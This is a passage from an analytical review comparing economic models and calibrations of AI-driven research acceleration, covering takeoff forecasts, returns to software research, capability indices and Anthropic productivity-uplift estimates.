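These dates span less than three years, compared with 21 years for the horizon parameter Kwa criticised. The measurements are still poor. The fast doubling time comes from Anthropic surveys in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of its coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo also expects staff to overestimate their own gains.

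All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The methods are not fully independent, because they share the same projections of compute and staff. Lifland had also seen results from the simplified uplift model before he chose his uplift parameters.

### How judgement affects takeoff

The takeoff forecasts are most sensitive to the slope of AI's research taste. The next table applies each forecaster's 2026 taste estimates to Lifland's December 2025 values, with beta fixed at 0.315. It covers only improvements in taste and omits the upper limit.

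| Taste estimates | Slope | Top researcher relative to the median | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

The three forecasters are therefore on different sides of the threshold. Lifland's uncertainty covers both sides, and 38% of the December 2025 simulations with his parameters had a taste-only singularity. When Jaffe and Sherburn ran the group's model with their faster trend, a taste-only singularity became much more likely.

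AI can reach superintelligence as compute grows, even without a taste-only singularity. In the December version, Lifland's parameters gave a 26% chance of reaching it within a year of the Automated Coder and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the simulation leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The summer version makes very fast takeoffs less likely, because a company must now train a new model before it benefits from better software.

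The forecasters also adjust the dates. With Halstead's parameters, the summer version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He considered this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. All the group's current forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

In a discussion of the summer update, one reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not moved closer together, even though Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Kokotajlo had written in December that he expected little evidence about takeoff speeds within the next year, and that at that stage disagreements over how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence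 about individual parameters.

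## Tadepalli's calibration with task lengths and running costs

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, combines the growth rate of time horizons with the falling cost of running AI systems to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if hardware and human staff stayed fixed. Unlike the AI Futures Project, he does not need to know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

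### One number for AI progress

In the standard Jones equation, research effort is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, and enough copies of a weak AI model can replace a strong model. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

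He therefore divides AI research into many tasks and describes AI by two quantities. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of compute, counting only the hardware that runs the AIs doing the research. The tasks are complements (sigma is below one), and people have to do the ones that AI can't.

Research still raises the level of technology, A, according to the Jones equation, but A now has two separate effects:

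share of tasks only humans can do = A^(−mu)

efficiency = c × A^eta

Mu and eta measure how strongly better technology improves capability and efficiency, and c is a constant. The human-only share never reaches zero, so the model does not require full automation. Its results depend on how fast that share shrinks.

If AI gets better at a task it can already do, the model treats this as a gain in efficiency, as if AI did the task as well as before but at lower cost. The model therefore still assumes that quantity can replace quality within a single task, which Tadepalli finds easier to accept than the same assumption about research as a whole.

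### Why each condition fails without the other

Let L be the number of human researchers and X the amount of AI labour, measured as the equivalent number of researchers. Two limits then apply to research effort:

effort ≤ L + X

effort ≤ L / (human-only share)^(1/(1 − sigma))

The second is the limit that also appears in Davidson's 2023 model. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough hardware for AI labour equal to 9,000 more. If AI can do half the tasks and sigma is 0.61, even unlimited efficiency could raise effort only to the equivalent of about 6,000 researchers, because the 1,000 people still have to do the other half.

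Now suppose efficiency stays the same while AI learns to do more tasks. Effort reaches 10,000 when AI can do 90% of them. Greater capability then adds nothing, because the company is spreading the same AI labour over more tasks. With a fixed total workforce, progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

Sustained acceleration therefore requires both of these returns to exceed one:

efficiency returns = lambda × eta / beta

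capability returns = lambda × mu / [(1 − sigma) × beta]

Efficiency returns are the value of r for inference efficiency. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by the human-only tasks doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether growth speeds up or slows down.

### Efficiency returns of 1.07

Tadepalli estimates both returns with the growth-ratio shortcut. For efficiency, he divides growth of 0.92 log points a year by growth in research staff of 0.86:

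0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

In ordinary terms, efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four published rates. The fall in inference prices gets half the weight, and three estimates of training efficiency get a sixth each. Using the price estimate alone would raise the returns to 1.36. The staff figure combines OpenAI's headcount with a count of staff at several AI companies.

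### From task lengths to capability returns of 3.45

Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only totals.

Tadepalli uses time horizons instead. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, so the human-only share is the share of researchers' working hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon. He also assumes that working hours are Pareto-distributed across task lengths, which makes the share spent on tasks longer than T proportional to T^(−k). With his estimate of 1.31 for k, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining human-only work.

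Tadepalli estimated k from tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. Skilled people had completed 96 of the longer-format tasks under timed conditions, and he fitted the distribution to the 15 that took them more than four hours. The table shows how this leads to capability returns of 3.45.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the time horizon | Doubles every 131 days | 1.93 log points a year |
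| Part of that growth due to software | × 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Rate at which human-only work shrinks | × 1.31 | 1.16 |
| Growth of the limit set by human-only tasks | ÷ (1 − 0.61) | 2.97 |
| Capability returns | ÷ 0.86 | 3.45 |

The doubling time comes from METR (2026) and covers models released since 2023. The calibration uses GATE's default sigma of 0.61 because no one has estimated substitution between AI research tasks. At these rates, software progress alone would shrink human-only research work by 69% a year, compared with Jones and Tonetti's historical rate of 1.7% for the tasks of US private business.

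The software share of 0.46 relies on *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same, to estimate the effect of extra compute on the time horizon. The remaining growth in horizons implied algorithmic progress of 1.27 log points a year, compared with about 1.50 for training compute, so algorithmic progress makes up 46% of their sum.

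Their own forecasting model assumes that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. The 1.27 figure does not depend on that assumption. But if the assumption is right, software's contribution would stop once hardware stopped growing, and Tadepalli's calculation requires it to continue.

### What the simulation found

To see how uncertain the result is, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. He let k vary from 0.52 to 1.87, for example, and sigma from zero to 0.83.

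| Quantity | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The median for capability is well below the central estimate because the central values of k and sigma are both in the upper part of their ranges.

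Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. Tadepalli considers this finding more robust than the 49% figure because it does not depend on whether either return is above one. He also suggests, based on this finding, that a government trying to slow AI progress should focus on efficiency. In his model, reducing efficiency returns by about 6% from the central estimate would prevent an explosion, however fast capability improved.

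He then calculated how much of the uncertainty would disappear if researchers knew one input exactly. He measured uncertainty as the variance of the outcomes across draws, counting each draw as one if an explosion occurs and zero if it doesn't. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of it on average. Knowing the growth of research inputs would remove 11%, k and sigma 2% each, and the growth of time horizons almost nothing. Knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

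These percentages do not measure data quality. Time horizons contribute little because the capability condition usually holds by a wide margin, so moderate errors in the time horizons rarely change the outcome. The analysis also excludes uncertainty about anything the model omits.

### Why 49% is not a probability

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He says it is not the probability of an explosion. He thinks that even if the model were correct, the data would be too noisy and too specific to past AI development to give a precise probability.

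Other reasonable choices would change the result. If Tadepalli had used only the price estimate for efficiency, the efficiency condition would have held in about 74% of draws instead of 56%. If he had set the growth of research inputs at 1.15, the top of his range, the condition would have held in about 29%.

The simulation also understates how much the sources' estimates differ. One of the four efficiency estimates counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and is 0.09 log points a year. This estimate lowers the average, but the simulation practically never draws a rate that low, because Tadepalli set the spread by averaging the sources' own margins of error. On fixed hardware, 0.09 could be the most relevant of the three training estimates, and it would give efficiency returns of about 0.1.

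### The Pareto assumption

A Pareto distribution has the same k wherever the fit begins, but Tadepalli's estimate rises from 0.52 for tasks longer than one hour to 0.73 above two hours and 1.31 above four. The sample also underrepresents long tasks. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and Tadepalli left out the rest. The longest task in his sample took 18.5 hours, while research projects can take months. Leaving out long tasks makes long work look rarer than it is, which raises k.

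Counting tasks instead of hours gives another check on k. If task lengths follow a Pareto distribution with index a, the total hours at each length follow one with index a − 1, because longer tasks contain more hours. For METR's tasks above four hours, Tadepalli's index by number of tasks is 1.74, which implies a k of 0.74 instead of 1.31. Either 15 tasks are too few to measure the distribution, or the distribution isn't Pareto.

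The table shows how much this matters, with the other inputs at their central values.

| Data used for k | k | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| METR tasks above four hours (Tadepalli's choice) | 1.31 | 3.45 |
| METR tasks above one hour | 0.52 | 1.37 |
| METR tasks above four hours, converted from numbers of tasks | 0.74 | 1.95 |
| Open-source software work above four hours | 1.87 | 4.93 |
| GDPval, converted from numbers of tasks | 0.34 | 0.90 |

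The software work comes from a study in which METR asked developers for jobs of two hours or less, so long tasks are missing there too. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, most of which have little to do with AI research, and its estimate relies on two published figures for task length. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that capability returns are below one. Capability returns would fall below one at any k under 0.38. If sigma were zero, they would also be below one at a k of 0.52, where they would be 0.53.

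### What time horizons leave out

Tadepalli's calculation uses only the growth rate of time horizons, which is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong, but this has not been tested.

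Some tenfold increases in the time horizon may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Horizons have passed through that range since 2023, so the 131-day doubling time could be too short for longer tasks. However, later data show no slowdown, as METR's estimates rise from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, a doubling time of under four months. With the other inputs unchanged, capability returns would fall to one only if the doubling time lengthened to about 15 months.

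The assumption that AI can do all tasks up to a certain length is harder to defend. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its tasks have clearer goals than real work and that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

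Some research tasks may stay hard for AI even when they are short. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. If AI remained unable to do a tenth of research work because it required this kind of judgement, research effort could never exceed about 350 times what the human staff could produce alone. AI progress could still become much faster, but the acceleration would eventually end.

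### Mismatched periods and uncounted AI labour

The growth-ratio shortcut requires efficiency and research effort to be measured over the same period, and Tadepalli acknowledges that his are not. His data on staff growth mostly cover the period since late 2022, the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the other efficiency estimates start in 2012. With efficiency returns of 1.07, a mismatch of only 7% is enough to change the conclusion.

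The price trend also depends on the level of performance. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on a graduate-level science test and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. These figures include the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between providers. If AI research depends mostly on tasks near the limit of what AI can do, the average rate of decline could be far too low.

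The mismatch probably has the opposite effect on the capability estimate. The software share fits a period when horizons doubled about every seven months, but Tadepalli applies it to the faster trend since 2023. If compute grew no faster in the later period and had the same effect on horizons, software must have caused about 65% of the growth, and capability returns would be 4.9.

Tadepalli also assumes that AI itself contributed little research during these years, so research effort grew as fast as staff. If AI tools had added just 6% a year to effort, efficiency returns would fall to one. This assumption will be harder to defend with newer data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range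 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concludes that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Experiments and superhuman skill

Tadepalli allows for experimental compute only in the upper end of his range for research inputs, which lowers efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. The 0.80 figure still assumes that experiments increase along with AI labour. If they do not, and compute has the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill assume in a Cobb-Douglas function, the returns to labour alone are 0.27. Tadepalli calls his paper a theory of how AI labour can contribute to an explosion, not a full account of compute.

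Leaving out superhuman skill could bias the result the other way. Capability covers only tasks that humans can do, so an AI that chose research directions far better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. The efficiency data would not capture most of this gain, because they track the cost of matching earlier models' scores. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by research taste, which is central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

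Tadepalli also considers the model unsuitable for a period in which AI does all the research. No human-only tasks would be left, so the capability condition would disappear and acceleration would depend only on efficiency returns.

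## The Elasticity Institute's calibration with a capability index

Tadepalli's calculation needs the distribution of task lengths in AI research, which nobody has measured well. Economists at the Elasticity Institute avoid this problem by measuring AI capability with a single index of benchmark scores. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each extra index point would have to raise research effort for AI progress to keep accelerating if human labour and compute stayed fixed. They then compare the result with Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity.

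### Multiplying the elasticities around a loop

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another, with everything else held constant. Lambda, for example, is the elasticity of the pace of algorithmic progress with respect to research effort.

Each step in a feedback loop has its own elasticity, and the strength of the loop is their product. Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise AI capability by 2%, and that 1% more capability raises research effort by 0.3%. Then 1% better algorithms raise research effort by 2 × 0.3%, or 0.6%. If any step has an elasticity of zero, the loop's strength is also zero.

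For AI research, progress accelerates if

returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first factor is r, or lambda/beta. The other two factors replace the assumption in simpler models that research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Under that assumption, the product of these two factors is one, so the condition is just that r must exceed one. If people still do most of the research, or compute limits experiments, effort responds less to capability and r must be higher. Ho and Whitfill divided r by three to allow for fixed compute. Here that correction belongs in the second factor, so r can include every research input.

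### The 15% threshold

For the first factor, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that research effort does too, since both staff and experimental compute have roughly tripled annually. This gives an r of ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

The Elasticity Institute measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, gives the scale's two fixed points as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

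Across the models in Epoch AI's data, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each log point of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, so 6.5 is the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute. They assume that a proportional improvement in algorithms raises the index as much as the same proportional increase in compute, which may not hold if algorithmic progress depends on scale.

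There is almost no evidence on the second factor, so they solve for it:

1 × response × 6.5 > 1, so response > 0.15

Each index point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. (All percentages per point here are continuous rates.) Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

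For a rough comparison, they take the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point, so the condition is not met. The product of the three factors is 0.56. To reach one, the uplift over those 16 points would have had to be nearly 12-fold.

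In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Other values for the inputs

Cunningham and colleagues use only a threefold rate of algorithmic progress in their calibration. The table substitutes other published rates into their condition and leaves everything else unchanged. These calculations are not in their paper.

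| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | r | Required rise in research effort per index point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | No |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | No |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | No |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | Yes |

The answer changes at about sevenfold a year. Ho's best guess of tenfold is above that, but his interval extends well below it.

The index provides a weak check on these rates. GPT-5 came out about 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scores 20 points more, a gain of about 17 points a year. Threefold better algorithms and 4.5-fold more training compute each year would add 17 points. Tenfold better algorithms would raise that to 25 points, and would match the observed gain only if training compute had grown about 1.4-fold a year. Two models from different companies are too few to establish which rate is right, especially as their training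 compute is uncertain.

Faster growth in research effort would instead lower r. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding systems grew 100-fold in six months, which implies that AI labour is expanding extremely quickly. If AI labour were 5% of research spending and kept growing at that pace for a year, r would fall to 0.73 and the requirement would rise to 21%. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they don't know AI labour's share of research spending and their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024, before coding systems used much compute.

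They also describe a way to estimate the response of effort without asking anyone about productivity. If companies minimise costs, the response equals AI labour's share of research spending multiplied by gamma, which measures how much one index point adds to the value of a given number of AI researchers. A 2023 study of the trade-off between training and inference compute implies a gamma of 0.15 to 0.3. Each doubling of training efficiency would then be worth one to two doublings of AI researchers, which is roughly the range that Greenblatt and Davidson disagreed over.

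If r is one and gamma is 0.3, progress accelerates only if AI labour's share of spending exceeds 51%. If gamma is 0.15, even a share of 100% falls just short. Under this method, a response of 9% per point already requires a share of 29% to 58%, but Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still low. If so, either the fourfold uplift is too high or gamma is too low.

### The fourfold uplift

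Anthropic published the fourfold figure in its system card for Mythos Preview. According to METR (2026), it came from a Slack poll of 130 people.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by 40 percentage points on average. Fortune reported that the 16 developers had expected AI to make them faster, but that it made them slower. Newer experiments are harder to run. In a follow-up by METR (2026), some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

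Working faster also doesn't necessarily make work more valuable by the same factor. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work was ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times. AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even when they matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard for a project that doesn't need one.

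Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that "productivity uplift" could mean several things. A fourfold uplift could mean that a company is as productive as if it had four times the staff, or as if its existing staff did everything four times as fast, which is worth much more. The article's low-confidence guess for Anthropic's uplift in the second sense is about 1.55.

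Output figures have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. METR (2026) derived a formula to convert the increase in code into a productivity gain for researchers, who also spend time on other work. In the simplest case, where the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work (sigma) is one, the gain is 8^b, where b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If b was a third, they became twice as productive. With a sigma of 0.5, they became 1.9 times as productive, so the result barely depends on sigma.

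Even an accurate estimate of staff uplift would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs compute. Anthropic estimated that fourfold uplift made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research doubts that doubling would take that much. With a labour exponent of 0.55, fourfold faster staff would make algorithmic progress 2.15 times as fast. If a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which staff do not speed up, overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. On the same assumptions, an uplift of 5.3 would double it.

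The next table shows the calibration with such corrections, using r = 1 and a gap of 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues note that labour is only part of research, but they do not calculate the effect.

| Uplift for staff | Labour's weight in research | Rise in research effort per index point | Product of the three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 4.8% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 2.9% | 0.19 |
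| 2 | 0.55 | 2.4% | 0.15 |
| 1.55 | 0.55 | 1.5% | 0.10 |

With a labour weight of 0.55, the condition fails even if algorithms improve tenfold a year, since the product is then 0.65. The tenfold case meets the condition only if the whole fourfold gain counts as extra research effort.

The 16-point gap is uncertain too. The uplift concerns Mythos Preview, but the gap is measured to Opus 4.8. Scores for the newest models are also imprecise because few benchmarks are hard enough for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a 95% interval of 158 to 169 for the model's score on the company's own version of the index, which isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

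### A rising response

Cunningham and colleagues do not expect the response to stay at 9%. They think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The recent rate could therefore be higher than the average over all 16 points. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the response over those points would have just reached the threshold.

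They see signs of such a rise in how well AI makes research decisions. In one comparison by Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The evidence from the survey of technical workers is less clear. Respondents put the gain in the value of their work at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold a year later, but expected only 2.5-fold by March 2027, which would be a smaller proportional increase than in the previous year.

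A loop below the threshold can still make progress faster while other inputs grow. On a balanced growth path, the feedback multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by

1 / (1 − product of the three factors)

Efficiency would eventually grow 2.3 times as fast as without feedback if the product is 0.56, and 1.2 times as fast if it is 0.19. In both cases, progress would slow if staff and compute stopped growing.

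In September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, though it saw early signs of possible acceleration. The roughly doubled pace that METR found in October is compatible with a feedback loop on either side of the threshold.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

The condition involves only the capabilities that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" and those that raise economic output "broad". Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not, for example if AI became superhuman at optimising code but lacked the data to learn other kinds of work. The gains would probably be largest where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and software, and could be much smaller elsewhere. They might still spread if a narrow system found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, for instance.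 Anthropic considers a dramatic acceleration through narrow capabilities unlikely by default. It expects that this would require AI either to replace many senior researchers or to have extreme specialised skills, which its staff would notice.

An acceleration could also end early because AI improves only some of the algorithms that training requires. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute. Reducing the compute for one of them to zero doubles efficiency, and any further gains have to come from the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt.

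The Elasticity Institute cites an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. Newer models do better at this kind of task. In tests that METR ran for Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than the company's public models on a budget version of the NanoGPT task, but remained below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments.

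## Why published calibrations disagree

Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to AI research at exactly 1, Tadepalli at 1.07, and Davidson and Houlden at 1.2. These figures measure different things, although they look close. The table compares the calibrations that give a number for software research. It leaves out Jones and Tonetti, who measure automation in the whole economy, and the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which depends on several sectors.

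| Calibration | What "returns" counts | Compute among the inputs? | Efficiency | Data | Value (range) | Sigma | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of tests | Indirectly | Running | 2013–2024 | 0.83 (0.58–1.07) | – | Progress probably fades |
| Davidson, 2023 | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort | No | Training | Image recognition from 2012 | 1.25 (0.8–5) | 0.67 | Takeoff in about three years |
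| Eth and Davidson | The same, plus new capabilities | No | Training, adjusted | Mainly 2012–2022 | 1–4, or 0.5–2 on fixed hardware | – | Acceleration is plausible |
| Davidson and Houlden | The same, per doubling of labour alone | Held fixed | Training, adjusted | Mainly 2012–2022 | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 1 | About a 60% chance of three years' progress in one |
| *GATE* | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research spending | No | One figure for both | Borrowed estimates | 0.44 (wide) | 0.61 | 23% economic growth in 2027 |
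| Ho and Whitfill, language papers | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of papers | No | Training | Various years | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 1 | Below one if only labour grows |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of labour and compute | Yes | Training | 2022–2025 | 0.96 (0.93–0.99) | 1 | Below one if only labour grows |
| AI Futures Project | Gains in research taste relative to beta | Yes | Training | Mostly judgement | 0.79–1.20 | 0.87 | Forecasters fall on both sides of one |
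| Cunningham and colleagues | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of all inputs | Yes | Training | 2012–2025, mixed | 1.00 | – | Feedback loop at 0.56, below the threshold |
| Tadepalli | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of staff | No | Mostly running | 2012–2025, mixed | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 0.61 | Efficiency is very near the threshold |

The ranges are not comparable either. The chess and language-paper ranges are 90% intervals, while Tadepalli's is a 95% interval. Eth and Davidson's range is based on judgement, and the narrow range for OpenAI comes from varying only compute's share of spending.

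Sigma also refers to different kinds of substitution. In *GATE* and Davidson's 2023 model, it describes substitution between tasks across the economy. Tadepalli applies *GATE*'s value to tasks within AI research, and notes that a 2024 growth model by Korinek and Suh uses 0.5. For the AI Futures Project, and for Davidson and Houlden, sigma describes how easily labour replaces experimental compute. A sigma of 0.61 in one model therefore doesn't contradict a sigma of 1 in another that measures a different kind of substitution.

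### Converting the estimates

Ord's figures need converting before comparison, because he defines r as 1 + lambda − beta instead of lambda/beta. For chess, with a lambda of 0.39 and a beta of 0.48, his definition gives 0.91 instead of about 0.83. With *GATE*'s assumed lambda of 0.4 and beta of 0.32, it gives 1.08 instead of 1.25. The two definitions agree only if beta is one or lambda equals beta.

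Cunningham and colleagues start from a similar quantity, the percentage change in the speed of progress (dA/dt) when efficiency rises by 1%. They write that earlier studies, including those by Erdil and colleagues and by Eth and Davidson, found this to be below one without additional feedback loops. With human labour fixed, the quantity is 1 − beta, so it is below one whenever ideas get harder to find, even if r is 4.

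Most of the other differences arise because the estimates make different assumptions about which inputs grow. The next table converts the estimates to two common definitions. In one, labour and experimental compute grow together. In the other, only labour grows, and compute has the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill assume in a Cobb-Douglas function.

| Calibration | Published value | All inputs grow | Only labour grows |
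|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language papers | 1.89 | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Davidson and Houlden, without their adjustments | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.47 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision papers | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Greenblatt | 0.90 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

With only labour growing, every estimate is below one. But this column assumes that a doubling of efficiency is worth exactly one doubling of research labour. In their appendix, Ho and Whitfill write the relationship more generally, with automated research effort proportional to A^c. Putting this into the Jones equation changes the threshold from r > 1 to c × r > 1. If only labour grows, the condition becomes

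c × labour's weight × r > 1

The value of c is 1 for running efficiency. For training efficiency, c also depends on how much more useful a better-trained model is, and Davidson and Houlden in effect set it to 2.

Davidson and Houlden estimate r at 1.2 and Ho and Whitfill estimate it at 0.42, both from computer vision. Most of the difference comes from two upward adjustments that only Davidson and Houlden make. They double r for capability and raise it by a further 45% for post-training, which together make it 2.9 times as large. The two papers' downward adjustments are similar in size. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by about 0.30 to account for fixed hardware and for ideas getting harder to find, while Ho and Whitfill multiply it by 0.33 to account for fixed compute.

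*GATE*'s 0.44 is close to Ho and Whitfill's 0.42 only by coincidence, because Epoch AI's reduction has nothing to do with fixed experimental compute.

Some of the estimates cannot be converted. Chess tests combine labour and computing time in unknown proportions. The AI Futures Project's ratio measures how quickly AI's research taste improves, which past efficiency data do not record. No established method converts training efficiency into running efficiency, although Tadepalli points out that their average growth rates are similar, at 0.99 and 1.17 log points a year.

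### A grid of possible values

The same formula gives very different results when the growth rates change. The next table divides five published rates of efficiency growth by two published rates of input growth, all in log points a year. The input rates are 0.86, which counts only staff at AI companies, and 1.10, which assumes that staff and experimental compute both triple every year. The highest efficiency rate is the tenfold annual gain from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

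| Efficiency growth | What it measures | r if inputs grow by 0.86 | r if inputs grow by 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.92 | Tadepalli's average of four estimates | 1.07 | 0.84 |
| 1.10 | Training efficiency of language models, tripling yearly | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 1.17 | Running efficiency, inferred from prices | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| 2.30 | All of training, including post-training | 2.67 | 2.09 |

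The efficiency rates differ by a factor of about 26, and the two input rates by a factor of only 1.3. But most of the spread in efficiency comes from the top and bottom rows. The three middle rates also differ by a factor of about 1.3, so among them the choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of efficiency estimate. Changing the input rate is enough to move Tadepalli's average across the threshold.

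The bottom of the range depends on how modellers interpret Gundlach and colleagues' retraining experiments. Tadepalli's estimate of 0.09 leaves out the whole switch to transformers. Cunningham and colleagues report the gain at a small scale, about 1.5-fold (0.41 log points) a year. That figure includes what transformers contribute at that scale, and it gives an r of 0.37 to 0.47. Both estimates are well below one, but they imply very different amounts of progress on fixed hardware.

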